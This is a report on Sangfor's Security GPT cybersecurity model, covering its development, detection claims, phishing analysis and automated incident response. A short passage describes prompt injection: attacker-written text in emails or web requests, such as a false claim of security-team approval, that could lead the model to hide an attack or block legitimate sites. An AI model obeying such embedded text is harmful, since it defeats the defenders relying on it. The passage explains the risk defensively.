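# Sangfor Security GPT: a large language model for security operations

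## What Security GPT is and how it has developed since 2023

Security GPT (安全GPT) is a family of large language models for cybersecurity that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies launched on 18 May 2023. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise records and write. Sangfor uses its models to find attacks in customers' network traffic and to help customers' security staff investigate and deal with the findings.

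Sangfor (深信服 in Chinese) was founded in 2000 and is headquartered and listed in Shenzhen. It sells security products, cloud infrastructure and networking equipment. According to its *2025年度环境、社会和公司治理（ESG）报告* (2026), more than 100,000 organisations used its products at the end of 2025, and it operated in about 30 countries and regions.

### Alerts, XDR and fine-tuning

Security GPT's users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of what the team receives is alerts, which are notices from security products, such as firewalls or laptop protection software, that an event may be an attack. Older products raise alerts by comparing files and traffic with a library of known attack patterns. They can block some attacks immediately, but a person has to investigate the rest. *信息安全深度剖析6* (熊 and 库, 2023), an industry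 study for the stockbroker Guosen Securities, describes the large amount of manual work that results from inaccurate alerts and complicated logs.

Estimates of the severity of alert overload vary by source. Qi An Xin, a Chinese rival of Sangfor, says that only about 1 percent of alerts are ever examined, according to 熊 and 库. *AI变成“黑手”之后，网络安全能否迎来时代的“主升浪”？* (松果财经, 2026) cites research from the USENIX Security conference for the claim that close to 99 percent of a SOC's alerts are false alarms. Neither figure deserves much weight, because Qi An Xin sells an AI assistant for this problem, and the share of false alarms depends on which products a team runs and how it has configured them. Still, it is undisputed that real attacks are hidden among more alerts than security teams have time to read.

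Extended detection and response (XDR) reduces the number of separate alerts an analyst has to review by joining related records. Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment, which starts a program that contacts a server abroad. The laptop's protection software might raise two alerts and a network sensor a third. An XDR platform collects the telemetry (the records that computers, networks and security products send for analysis) from both sources and shows the analyst one incident with three steps. Sangfor's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), describes its XDR in similar terms: the platform gathers traces of an attacker's path with its own network and endpoint tools, correlates them automatically and presents a complete incident. Someone still has to decide whether the incident is real, how far it went and what to do about it, and vendors thought a language model could help with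 this work.

A general model is trained on plenty of writing about security, but raw logs and attack traffic look little like ordinary prose. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished general model further on a smaller, specialised collection to adjust its internal settings to the field. This costs far less than training from nothing, because the model already handles ordinary language. Google made its security model Sec-PaLM by fine-tuning its general model PaLM on material about software vulnerabilities, malicious programs and known attackers. 熊 and 库 think the method suits security unusually well, since logs, alerts and intelligence reports already form a kind of standardised language. That seems right for summarising an incident, but less obviously so for detection, where an attacker has written part of the text to fool whoever reads it.

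### The launch of May 2023

Microsoft had already announced a similar product, Security Copilot, on 28 March 2023. It combines OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with Microsoft's own security model. Through a chat box, analysts can ask for a summary of a vulnerability, submit a file, web address or piece of code for analysis, or call up incidents and alerts from other security tools. The product drew on the 65 trillion security signals that Microsoft said it collected every day. Microsoft meant it to assist analysts, not replace them, and it was still in preview in September 2023.

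Sangfor held its own launch 51 days after Microsoft's announcement. The most detailed account, *秉持 AI First 战略，GPT 助力安全领先一步* by 刘 and 刘 (2023), two analysts at the stockbroker Zheshang Securities, describes three live demonstrations on Sangfor's XDR platform. One covered the detection of advanced threats. In an accompanying company test, the model caught 95.7 percent of them, against 45.6 percent for Sangfor's older engine. In another, the user investigated an attack through conversation with the model, asking to see the contents of a data packet, having the attack technique explained, tracing the affected machine and looking up the attacker. Sangfor said this work would take minutes instead of hours. In the last, the user asked which widely publicised vulnerabilities the organisation had, how many there were and how severe they were, and the system linked each one to the person responsible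 for the affected business.

*深信服布局人工智能 发布安全技术应用* (2023), a short 环球网 news report on the event, does not mention "GPT" and refers only to generative AI for security. It reports that Sangfor hoped to bring the technology to all its security products and services, not just XDR.

刘 and 刘 use Microsoft's Security Copilot as the benchmark for Sangfor's product. The two have similar chat interfaces, but Microsoft presented an assistant that draws on the findings of other tools, while in Sangfor's opening demonstration the language model did the detecting itself. Microsoft also named the model it had built on.

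Sangfor's company timeline lists Security GPT as the first self-developed security model in China. 耿 (2023) makes a narrower claim in *经营性现金流改善明显，安全 GPT 前景广阔*, a note for Guoyuan Securities, that it was the first enterprise-grade security language model a company had publicly demonstrated in China. By autumn 2023, Qi An Xin, DBAPPSecurity, NSFOCUS and others had similar products, so any lead was a matter of months.

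### What Sangfor has disclosed about the model

At the launch, Sangfor said it had built Security GPT from large-model algorithms, threat intelligence (records of known attackers, their tools and their addresses) and security knowledge. This general description omits the most important detail, which is the model Sangfor started from.

Brokers' accounts of how Sangfor built Security GPT are hard to reconcile. 刘 and 刘 call it self-developed and entirely under Sangfor's control, and say it does not rely on open-source model services. In the same passage, they write that Sangfor fine-tuned a general large model with its knowledge of threats and attack techniques. Less than six months later, 耿 described Security GPT as a specialised model that Sangfor had trained from several open-source base models. In April 2024, another broker's note, *业绩实现平稳增长，海外业务表现亮眼* (2024), again called it "self-developed".

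Most of this evidence would be consistent if "services" meant only models hosted by other companies. Sangfor could have downloaded an open-source model and trained it further on its own machines, without sending a query to anyone else's service. It could then truthfully say that it had done the training itself and that the data stayed in China. 刘 and 刘 were addressing concern about the data leaving China when they noted that the training data sat on Sangfor's managed cloud. "Self-developed" would then cover the tuning, the data and the engineering around the model, but not the base model. This is an inference, which Sangfor has neither confirmed nor denied in any document found so far. The two brokers agree that Sangfor started with somebody's general model, and that much seems fairly safe.

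No public document found so far names the base model, gives its size or describes the training set in a form that an outsider could check. Sangfor's English brochure of October 2024 claims training on "over 50 billion security data points", without defining a data point. If it is a token, the word fragment used to measure text for language models, then 50 billion is small beside the trillions used to train a general model, though ample for fine-tuning. If it is a log entry, the amount of text is many times larger. Sangfor's product page, *Where GenAI Meets Cybersecurity*, mentions data from more than 20,000 devices in real use, but that figure doesn't show how much data each device contributed or how Sangfor labelled it.

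The brochure also says the model learns continuously from real-world data, "in real time". 环球网 reported at the launch that Sangfor would keep tuning the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and it shifts towards those that score well. The company's security experts and cloud products would help it do this quickly. The same report mentions a separate connection to each customer's own logs and products, which allows a diagnosis of that customer's environment. Looking up a customer's logs to answer a question is different from training the model on them, and Sangfor's published descriptions do not make clear how much of the "learning" is of each kind, or how often the model itself changes.

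The base model matters more now than it did at launch. General models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a specialised model tuned from an open 2023 model would start far behind one tuned from a 2026 model. Sangfor has also not published whether it has replaced the base model since launch.

The English product page says that Sangfor "developed" Security GPT "over eight years". This very probably counts all of the company's AI work, since 刘 and 刘 date its first work on AI for security to 2016, eight years before Sangfor published its English brochure in 2024. They list more than ten areas where the company applied AI, including file analysis, behaviour detection and log analysis. Sangfor's own publications also show this earlier work. In October 2020, Sangfor wrote in its customer magazine that AI was an effective way to detect unknown threats (深信服, 2020), and the English brochure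 compares Detection GPT, the part of the product that finds attacks, with a small detection engine that Sangfor had been improving for four years.

But these were small, single-purpose models. The transformer, the "T" in GPT, had not yet been published in 2016, and 刘 and 刘 present the fine-tuning of a general model as Sangfor's response to the sudden arrival of GPT. It would be fairer to say that Sangfor had about seven years of experience with AI in security, and the resulting data, when it launched a language model it had probably built within months.

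### Versions since the launch

Security GPT had reached version 2.0 by 27 September 2023, and 熊 and 库 report that more than 50 customers were trying it. They do not give a release date for 2.0 or list its changes.

Version 3.0 followed in January 2024. It mainly added detection of phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. By then the model had also completed China's official filing for "deep synthesis" algorithms, the state's register for technology that generates content. Sangfor described it as the first security model in the country to do so.

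No dated source has been found for a numbered version after 3.0, and Sangfor's English material gives no version numbers. Sangfor had released the product outside China by October 2024. On 22 October, Sangfor (2024) published an English demonstration video in which the assistant, running on the company's XDR platform, summarises security trends and analyses incidents. The brochure, dated three days later, divides the product into Detection GPT, which looks for attacks on web applications, and Operation GPT, which helps run the SOC. Operation GPT can either answer questions as an assistant (Assisted-Pilot) or investigate alerts without being asked (Auto-Pilot). Customers could use both products with Omni-Command, the XDR platform that Sangfor sells abroad, and could also use Detection GPT with Cyber Command, its product for monitoring network traffic.

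During 2025 Sangfor made Security GPT part of a broader "AI security platform", in which the model runs both in the cloud and on endpoints (users' computers and servers). Within about two years, the product had gone from a demonstration on one platform to a component of several, roughly as Sangfor had announced at the launch.

### Customers, revenue and the name in 2026

The most recent customer count for Security GPT is nearly three years old. At the end of January 2024, half a year after the product went into service, stockbrokers reported more than 100 customers. The Chinese wording suggests installations and not just trials, but doesn't specify how many of these customers were paying. The 100,000 organisations in Sangfor's corporate reports are users of any Sangfor product, and the 20,000 devices on the product page are a source of training data, so neither figure is a newer count of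 Security GPT customers.

Sangfor does not appear to have published a revenue figure for Security GPT, and its company-wide numbers allow only a weak inference. Security revenue was 3.89 billion yuan in 2023, almost unchanged from 2022. Zheshang's 刘 (2026) puts it at 3.54 billion yuan in 2025, down 2.5 percent from 2024 and 9 percent from 2023. 刘 attributes the decline to weak demand in China and price competition, which hurt mature products such as firewalls, so it does not show that Security GPT failed to sell. 刘 adds that XDR and managed security services, in which Sangfor's staff monitor a customer's systems, were growing fast from a small base. *营收增长企稳，AI 与海外业务有望带来新增长点* (2024) gives a similar explanation for 2023. Security GPT works inside XDR and the managed services, so any revenue it earns is probably counted there, but it has not been enough to make the security business grow.

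At the launch, 刘 and 刘 expected Security GPT to give Sangfor competitive advantages in several areas, but they did not change their revenue forecasts, which put the whole company at 14.2 billion yuan in 2025. Actual revenue was about 8.0 billion yuan. Most of that gap has nothing to do with a language model, but it is a reason to treat the brokers' praise with some caution.

In October 2026, 中财网's *AI智能体引爆网安升级潮 传统厂商迎产品价值重估* (2026) listed Sangfor among the vendors reporting growth in AI-related revenue, but again gave no figure for Security GPT. "AI-related" is also a broad category. A Soochow Securities research note, summarised the next day in 金融界's *东吴证券：AI智能体拓展安全边界 传统网安有望迎来新一轮产品升级* (2026), distinguishes new products that protect a customer's own AI systems from AI that makes existing security work more efficient. Security GPT belongs mostly to the second group, where revenue tends to come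 through larger platform contracts or renewals and is hard even for the seller to isolate.

The name Security GPT was still in use in April 2026, when it appeared in both 刘 and Sangfor's ESG report. Later evidence is thinner and points to other names. 钛媒体's *深信服发布多款AI新品* (2026) reported the August launch of an "AI-native security operations platform" without mentioning Security GPT. A machine-written item from September, 金融界's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布人工智能安全治理框架3.0，深信服、天融信等布局AI安全* (2026), refers to a product called "Sangfor AI". In a sponsored newsletter for readers abroad, Sangfor promotes "A3 SecOps", a framework for security work by agents. These are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. No announcement has surfaced that Sangfor has retired the name Security GPT. The company may well still use it for the models while selling platforms and agents built on them,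 but it has not explained how the old and new names relate.

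## How it detects attacks and phishing email

Security GPT looks for attacks in an organisation's web traffic, logs and email. Sangfor has documented the email feature in detail, including individual settings. For traffic, it has described the model's training data, the attacks it should detect and a few test results, but has said little about how the model detects them.

### From a web request to a verdict

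Sangfor trained Detection GPT, the part of the product that looks for web attacks, on HTTP traffic, logs and code. HTTP is the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange requests and replies. A request suits a language model because it is mostly plain text, including the page's address, some details about the browser and anything the visitor typed into a form. The operations platform that Sangfor launched in August 2026 also draws on identity and asset records, as well as network and endpoint data, according to 钛媒体.

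Most web traffic is encrypted, so a sensor along the route can detect a request but cannot read its contents. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) describes an unrelated detection system that reads the contents from the web server's logs, where the server records them after decryption. A firewall can also decrypt the traffic and inspect it. Detection GPT needs readable text to analyze, but Sangfor has not explained which arrangement it requires.

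Sangfor also has not disclosed how many requests the model processes. A busy organisation may handle millions a day, and a language model needs far more computing power per request than a conventional rule does. The usual solution is to discard the obviously harmless traffic first, using a filter that needs little computing power. The model would miss any attack the filter discarded. If the filter passed on 90 of every 100 attacks and the model caught 95.7 percent of those, the whole system would catch about 86.

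Older products rely on signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. *GRIDAI* (2025), a paper on writing signature rules with language models, includes a harmless sample rule for Suricata, a widely used open-source detection program. The rule raises an alert whenever the address in a web request contains ".abc", in upper or lower case. This check is fast and consistent, and the reason for each alert is clear, but it misses any attack that doesn't contain those characters.

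Suppose a detection rule looks for ".abc", which marks a type of private file that the server should never hand out. An attacker can replace the "a" with its numeric code, which web servers convert back to the letter. Good detection software also converts it back before checking the request against the rule, so the attacker may encode the letter twice and pad the address with meaningless text. If the server decodes twice, the request reaches the private file even though it doesn't contain ".abc".

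A language model can analyze the request as a whole. This particular string may not have appeared in its training data, but many ordinary requests did, and they rarely contain a plain letter written as a doubly encoded number. Sangfor says Detection GPT handles junk code, multiple layers of disguise, and zero-day attacks well. Zero-day attacks exploit flaws that have no fix yet. A new attack may have no signature to match, so a system that can analyze content has an advantage.

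Browsers also encode spaces and Chinese characters in harmless addresses, so encoding alone doesn't show that a request is an attack. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four general models, none of them Sangfor's, on 100 web attacks from public collections, 100 disguised versions and 40 harmless requests. The models were generally good at naming the type of attack and explaining its purpose, but poor at rating its severity. Disguising the attacks mainly made the models worse at explaining what an attack was for and how the attacker had hidden it.

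In a related detection task, the models caught 94.9 to 98.3 percent of attacks, compared with 88.9 percent for Burp, a conventional scanner. But they also flagged many harmless requests, while Burp flagged none of the 75 in the test. Sun and colleagues traced only 12.5 to 50 percent of the missed attacks to a failure of understanding. A model can evidently explain an attack correctly and still fail to flag it, so Security GPT's fluent explanations are not evidence that its verdicts are right.

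Sangfor has only partly documented those verdicts. It promises an automatic evaluation with a justification, a plain-language explanation and a ranking that puts critical events first. It has not disclosed whether the model gives a score or what score would trigger an alert. The model's exact role is also uncertain. *Large Language Models powered Malicious Traffic Detection* (2025) distinguishes three roles for a language model: classifier, encoder and predictor. A classifier gives the verdict itself, while an encoder turns traffic into numbers for another program to evaluate. Sangfor's description best fits a classifier, but a conventional engine could also make the decision, with the language model only explaining it.

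It is also unclear whether Sangfor's firewall runs Security GPT on live traffic. In *网安龙头企业，AI 开启云计算+安全新篇章*, a note for Cinda Securities, 庞 (2025) describes a local engine and a cloud engine that together stop new threats within 100 milliseconds. 庞 also writes that Sangfor uses Security GPT to detect threats and extract threat intelligence, which it supplies to the firewall as a cloud subscription. Perhaps the model analyzes threats in advance and the firewall only looks up the results. That would make the 100-millisecond figure easier to believe than if a large language model read each suspicious request while the visitor waited.

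### The launch test

Sangfor's main evidence for traffic detection is still the company test it presented in May 2023. 刘 and 刘 report that the test used 50 million samples, and they attribute the result to Security GPT together with XDR, not to the model alone. The combination flagged 95.7 percent of advanced threats, compared with 45.6 percent for the older (legacy) engine. 刘 and 刘 also report that 4.3 percent of the combination's alerts were false alarms, compared with 21.4 percent of the legacy engine's.

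For every 1,000 attacks in the sample, those percentages work out as follows.

| | Security GPT with XDR | Legacy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 957 | 456 |
| Attacks missed | 43 | 544 |
| False alerts | about 43 | about 124 |
| All alerts | about 1,000 | about 580 |

If 4.3 percent of Security GPT's alerts are wrong, its 957 correct alerts are the other 95.7 percent, so it raised 1,000 alerts and 43 were false. The legacy engine's 456 correct alerts are 78.6 percent of about 580, so about 124 were false. Security GPT therefore caught more than twice as many attacks with about a third of the false alerts. That would be impressive, because a more sensitive detector normally raises more false alarms.

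With 50 million samples, the result is unlikely to be luck, but Sangfor may have chosen samples that favoured its model. It has not published how many of them were attacks, what kinds they were or what made a threat "advanced". 庞 credits Sangfor's firewall, which has three built-in detection engines, with stopping 99.7 percent of attacks on software flaws and 100 percent of attacks that try to evade detection. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the legacy engine's 45.6 percent unless that engine was much weaker or the samples were much harder. If Sangfor picked attacks that older engines tend to miss, the legacy engine was almost certain to score low.

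It is also unknown how the test samples were labelled as attacks or harmless. Software presumably labelled most of the 50 million, since a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 70 years of full-time work. Any mistakes that this software shared with one of the two systems would have raised that system's score. Sangfor has also not identified the legacy engine or disclosed whether the model was trained on any of the test samples.

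The two percentages for Security GPT add up to exactly 100. This happens when the number of false alerts equals the number of missed attacks, which testers can achieve by adjusting how readily the system raises alerts. The sum may also be a coincidence, or someone may have reported one measurement in two ways.

In its October 2024 brochure, Sangfor gives a lower detection rate of 92.4 percent, from "tests using real attack data". It repeats the 4.3 percent figure but now calls it a "false positive rate". In August 2025, 庞 again quoted 95.7 percent. Sangfor has not said whether it ran a second test.

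### Why live traffic could give a different result

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that a system wrongly flags. It can be very different from the false-alarm share, which is the share of alerts that are wrong. *NSFGPT VS DeepSeek* describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NSFOCUS, which sells a competing security model, ran the test. DeepSeek-R1 flagged all 225 real attacks and 41 harmless events. NSFOCUS puts the false-positive rate at 54.67 percent, which implies that the test contained 75 harmless events. The false-alarm share was only about 15 percent (41 of 266 alerts) because attacks outnumbered harmless events three to one. In a real network, harmless events are far more common than attacks, so the same false-positive rate would produce a much higher false-alarm share.

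Suppose, for illustration, that Security GPT had a false-positive rate of 4.3 percent and that one event in 1,000 were an attack. In a million events, it would catch 957 of the 1,000 attacks, but it would also flag 42,957 of the 999,000 harmless events. About 98 percent of its 43,914 alerts would be false alarms.

For false alarms to make up no more than 4.3 percent of its alerts under the same conditions, the system could flag at most 43 of the 999,000 harmless events, or about one in 23,000. A false-positive rate of 4.3 percent would allow about a thousand times as many.

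Both descriptions of the 4.3 percent could be true of the launch test. If exactly half the samples were attacks, 43 false alerts for every 1,000 attacks would also be 43 for every 1,000 harmless events, or 4.3 percent by either measure. No published source confirms this mix, but testers often balance their samples this way. If Sangfor did, the low false-alarm share would be a poor guide to live traffic.

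Results from customers' networks would show how many false alerts Security GPT raises in practice. 庞 reports that more than 400 organisations had tested or used it in real environments by August 2025, so the data should exist, but Sangfor does not appear to have published it.

### Phishing email

Sangfor added phishing detection with version 3.0. 熊 and 库 (2025) report in *合同负债增长超 20%，AICP 和一朵云迎智算增长动能* that Sangfor also released version 4.0, a model for data security, in 2024.

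Many phishing messages used to be recognisable by their clumsy wording, but attackers can now write them with a language model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) sent test messages to 101 participants. Personalised messages that AI produced without human help had a click rate of 54 percent, the same as messages by human experts. The control messages had a click rate of 12 percent. AI-written messages need not resemble earlier ones, so a detector has to assess what a message asks the reader to do.

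A Thai-language Sangfor support article gives the clearest account of how Security GPT handles email. It describes a feature added to Sangfor's firewall in firmware 8.0.106. Sangfor now calls the firewall Athena NGFW (Tsui, *Introducing Athena NGFW v8.0.107*). An administrator connects the firewall to Sangfor's cloud platform, which requires a subscription, and enters a mailbox's account details. The firewall collects its incoming messages through IMAP or POP3, the standard methods for fetching mail, and forwards them to Security GPT in the cloud. The model, together with Sangfor's threat intelligence, checks the content for phishing links, malicious attachments and spoofing, in which a sender poses as someone else.

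If the system flags a message as phishing, it emails a warning to all recipients or only to administrators. Administrators can also turn on automatic blocking, which adds the message's link to an address list on the firewall. For attachments, the system can send the file's MD5, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, to Sangfor's endpoint product, which then quarantines matching files on users' computers. A log shows each message's severity, attack type, sender and recipient, and the model's analysis.

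The design limits how much protection this gives. The firewall reads a mailbox separate from the recipient's, and the article describes no step that removes a phishing message from the recipient's inbox, so someone may well open it before the warning arrives. Link blocking helps only people whose traffic passes through the firewall under a suitable policy. Changing a single byte changes a file's MD5, so an attacker can avoid the quarantine by altering the attachment slightly for each recipient. Although a language model reads the message, the automatic response still depends on matching known items. The subscription also limits the number of messages per day, and Sangfor does not explain what happens to messages over that limit.

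The only phishing figure found is a detection rate of 91.7 percent for well-hidden attacks, which 庞 reported in August 2025 without a sample size or test date. 庞 calls this several times better than traditional products but doesn't name any. There is no false-alarm figure, which administrators would need because people soon ignore warnings from a system that flags too many genuine messages. It is unclear whether the 91.7 percent applies to the firewall feature or to another version of the phishing model.

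Sangfor's cloud service has to read messages in plain text to judge them, including harmless ones that contain contracts, medical details or personal news. An encrypted connection protects the mail on its way to the cloud, but not from the service that receives it. In the support article, Sangfor does not state where the servers are, how long they keep a message or whether the company may use it for training. An automatic deletion setting clears messages from the mailbox that the firewall reads, but Sangfor does not say whether it also deletes any copies in the cloud.

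Under Sangfor's user agreement, customers do not have to upload data, but in many cases Sangfor cannot provide a service without it. A feature that analyses mail in the cloud clearly needs that data. Sangfor's privacy policy, which covers the firewall, defines users as the people and organisations that buy its products. An outsider who emails a customer is therefore not a user, and will usually not know that Sangfor's cloud processes the message. 庞 reports that Security GPT can also run on a customer's own premises, which could avoid this problem, but Sangfor documents the firewall feature only with cloud analysis.

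### Text written by attackers

Security GPT reads web requests and emails that an attacker may have written. Language models also receive their instructions as text, and they do not always distinguish those instructions from the content they are examining. An attacker can exploit this by including text aimed at the model, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the message. This is called prompt injection, and Sangfor's half-year report for 2026 lists it among the new risks of AI applications.

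An attacker who manipulates the model with instructions in the text it checks could hide an attack or make the model flag something harmless as malicious. If automatic link blocking is on, a false verdict could block employees from a legitimate website. Developers can reduce the danger by limiting what the model may do without approval and by running it alongside conventional engines, which do not follow instructions in the text they check. Sangfor has not published any test of how well Security GPT resists this kind of manipulation.

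## How it sorts alerts, investigates incidents and supports response

After a detector raises an alert, someone has to find out what happened and decide how to respond. Operation GPT does part of this work on Sangfor's XDR platform. Suppose a company's website lets visitors upload pictures, and an attacker instead uploads a web shell, a small program that lets them run commands on the server through a browser. Sangfor lists such uploads among the incidents Security GPT handles. It has not published a complete record of a real case, but its documents from 2023 onwards describe each step.

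### From telemetry to one incident

The upload leaves traces in several places. A network sensor records the request, and the protection software on the server detects that the web program has started a command line, which that program rarely does. The XDR platform collects these records without using a language model. According to Sangfor, it can also take data from other companies' products through APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate.

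Those products write their logs in different formats, so an engineer normally has to write rules for reading each one. Sangfor's undated A3 SecOps paper describes an agent that examines sample records, identifies the fields and writes the rules in hours instead of weeks or months. Sangfor then grades each source by what the platform can do with its logs. At the lowest level, the platform can read them. At the middle level, it can group alerts and suppress false ones, and only at the highest can it reconstruct an attack. A third-party firewall may therefore count as integrated but contribute little to an investigation.

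Sangfor's accounts differ on what joins alerts into one incident. Its product page describes this as a function of the platform, but an April 2024 press release credits Security GPT. Both may be true, if fixed rules make the obvious connections and the model looks for others. The A3 paper describes an agent that groups alerts with the same source and target, then compares their order, frequency and behaviour. For example, a few failed uploads and one odd command might each rank as minor but could together form one serious incident. The agent also checks each alert against the underlying activity before relying on it. Sangfor mentions no human approval at this stage.

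### Explanation, ranking and questions

Detection GPT ranks critical events first, by criteria that Sangfor does not give. In its October 2024 brochure, Sangfor says that Auto-Pilot investigates the incident itself, draws a diagram of the attacker's path and explains its conclusion with evidence. Without the model, an analyst would have to work out what a linked set of events means.

According to *AI重塑网络安全*, a 2026 industry report by 数说安全 that draws on a March 2026 briefing from Sangfor, small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) handle standard alerts and can contain a threat within milliseconds. Complicated cases go to an open-source model with 32 billion parameters. Sangfor fine-tunes the small models but has stopped fine-tuning models of 32 billion parameters or more. The report provides some details about the base models that Sangfor's own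 documents leave out. It also suggests that in difficult investigations, much of Sangfor's contribution is the data and tools around somebody else's general model.

The analyst can then ask Assisted-Pilot questions, such as which other machines the attacker reached. In its brochure, Sangfor promises text and charts on key security measures in three seconds. The model must first turn an everyday question into an exact search of the records, which is harder than answering quickly. *From Ambiguous Queries to Verifiable Insights*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, lists ambiguous questions, scattered data, weak specialist reasoning and unreliable searches as obstacles to using language models in a SOC. For example, an analyst might ask whether "this file" is on any other server, and the model might search for the file's name. If the attacker has renamed each copy, the search would find nothing,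 and the analyst could easily conclude that no other server has the file.

At the launch, Sangfor also demonstrated a search for vulnerabilities and the staff responsible for them, which would help here because the attacker may have used a flaw that other servers share. The list of flaws has to come from a scanner or software inventory, and the names from the customer's own records. The model adds the ability to search both in ordinary language. If the server's owner changed jobs last year and nobody updated the register, the model will name the wrong person with no sign of doubt. 刘 and 刘 report no accuracy figure for the demonstration.

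### Who approves the response

Responses to a web shell include quarantining the file, blocking the attacker's address and disconnecting the server. Sangfor's platform can do much of this using rules. According to the product page, it has predefined response policies and lets customers write their own. When no policy covers an incident, the team handles it manually and then creates a policy for the next time.

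The language model is supposed to judge whether a response suits the case. In the A3 paper, Sangfor describes an agent that considers how important the machine is, what depends on it and how a response would affect the business. In Observation Mode, the agent only recommends actions, and a person has to carry them out. In Mitigation Mode, the platform carries them out itself within policies the customer has set in advance, so people don't approve each action.

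Sangfor describes its ambitions differently to different audiences. 数说安全 reports that the company now treats people as one link in the AI's work and leaves them only a few key decisions. It considers this among the most aggressive AI strategies in China and advises medium-sized and large customers to keep human confirmation at key points in the response. In the A3 paper, written for readers abroad, Sangfor places itself at stage 3.5 on a four-stage scale that ends with AI running the work under human supervision. Its automation still depends on rules that people write, and people still have to handle exceptions.

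### How much time it saves

When Sangfor launched Security GPT in May 2023, it said the model cut the time needed to investigate an incident from 3–6 hours to 5–10 minutes, according to 刘 and 刘. The company has since published other figures.

| Document | Before | After | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, May 2023 | 3–6 hours per investigation | 5–10 minutes | 18 to 72 times |
| Brochure, October 2024 | Average time to detect and respond, not given | 85 percent less | About 7 times |
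| A3 paper, undated | 4–8 hours per investigation | 10–15 minutes | 16 to 48 times |

None of these figures comes with a description of a test. The brochure's figure covers detection and response as well as investigation, so it may be consistent with the others. The A3 paper also lists a threat containment time of under 10 minutes, which is shorter than its investigation time. Sangfor does not explain the difference, but the system presumably sometimes acts before the investigation is complete.

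The launch claim is believable for some incidents, because analysts spend much of their time collecting and reading records from different products, and software can do both quickly. But a demonstration uses a prepared incident, and the three to six hours could be how long a beginner with poor tools would take. XDR without a language model would already save part of that time.

A fair test would give the same incidents to analysts of known and similar skill, all using the same XDR platform. Half would use Security GPT for the first set of incidents but not the second, and the other half would do the reverse. The incidents would have to include false alarms and cases the model gets wrong, because checking a mistaken explanation also takes time. Reviewers who did not know which answers were produced with the model would check whether each analyst recognised the attack, found every affected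 machine and chose a suitable response, since closing a real attack quickly by mistake should not count as time saved.

Sangfor's staffing targets for its managed services are another way to judge the claim. 数说安全 reports that Sangfor planned to cut the first-line analysts in this service from about 50 to about 5 by August 2026, and to raise the number of customers per engineer from 17 to 30. The first target implies that software would do nearly all the initial sorting, but the second is less than a twofold increase. Engineers also have to talk to customers and repair damage, which faster investigations don't shorten. Sangfor does not appear to have published whether it met either target.

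### Omni-Command and the location of customer data

Sangfor brought Security GPT to its overseas XDR platform, Omni-Command, in April 2024. In the press release, the company said the model would cut false positives by 90 percent and shorten investigations from hours to minutes, but it again gave no test to support these claims. Sangfor now sells its security products under the name Athena, and the A3 paper refers to the platform as Athena XDR.

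Omni-Command takes in data from other products, and Sangfor has made its detection and operations models available through APIs and MCP, according to 数说安全. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A customer could in principle use Sangfor's models from another company's security platform.

Customers can install Omni-Command on their own premises or use a cloud XDR service. With the cloud service, Sangfor necessarily processes their telemetry. An on-premises installation can keep telemetry on site only if the language model also runs there, and neither the press release nor the brochure makes clear whether it does. Sangfor's assurance at the launch that data need not leave China referred to the model's training data on its managed cloud, so it doesn't show where incidents from customers abroad are analysed.

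Security GPT seems to be available for private as well as cloud deployment, since 数说安全 lists Sangfor as offering both. A Chinese supplier could hardly do without a private version. Several vendors told 数说安全 that over 90 percent of their government and corporate customers require systems confined to an internal network. Models of 7 to 32 billion parameters are small enough to run on a customer's own server. Analysis is probably weaker in a private installation, as other vendors reported that privately installed models lag well behind the best cloud models.

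In Sangfor's managed services, its experts must also see details of customers' incidents to correct the model's wrong or uncertain answers. The A3 paper describes how those corrections go back into the model's training. Sangfor does not explain whether one customer's corrections change the model that others use, or how it removes confidential information before training.

### The platform of August 2026

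On 28 August 2026, Sangfor announced an "AI-native security operations platform". 钛媒体 reports that several agents divide the work of detecting attacks, investigating them in depth and completing the response. Sangfor says it aims to close the speed gap between automated attacks and human defenders, partly by acting earlier instead of waiting for an alert. 钛媒体 gives no test results and does not say which actions need human approval.

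The August platform probably contains Security GPT. The A3 paper describes a very similar division of work among agents, with Security GPT as the layer that reasons about threats and directs the workflow, while XDR supplies the data and carries out actions. Security GPT is only one component of that design, so the platform is unlikely to be the same product under a new name. But the paper is undated and describes the overseas product, and 钛媒体 doesn't mention Security GPT. No source found establishes that the platform contains, renames or replaces it.

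### The patent application

According to ChinaTechNews' *Defensive AI Bolstered in China with Specialized Cybersecurity Patents* (2026), Sangfor also applied on 7 May 2026 for a patent on a method of analysing security events with a language model, and China's patent office published the application on 26 June as CN122293423A. The system takes signs of a threat from several kinds of logs and forms hypotheses about what is happening. It then gives numerical weights to the evidence for and against each hypothesis and writes a report.

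ChinaTechNews does not give the formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. For the web shell, one hypothesis is an attack and another is maintenance by an administrator. A file that can run commands might add 4 points to the attack hypothesis, and an unfamiliar address 2 more. If the company's records show approved maintenance on that server at that hour, the system might subtract 5, leaving 1. The maintenance hypothesis might gain 5 points from the same record and lose 2 for the unfamiliar address, leaving 3. Maintenance would then be the better explanation, although the attack scored higher before the system counted the maintenance record.

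A language model that starts with one explanation can easily write a persuasive account from only the facts that support it. Requiring rival hypotheses makes this harder, but the result still depends on the weights and on the evidence being real. An attacker who can forge a maintenance record could get the harmless explanation accepted.

Publication of a patent application does not mean that a patent has been granted. ChinaTechNews notes that China tightened its examination rules for AI in January 2026, so applying an existing model to a new task is no longer enough for a patent. It says the method reduces false alerts but reports no test. There is no evidence so far that Security GPT or the August platform uses the method.

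### How it can fail

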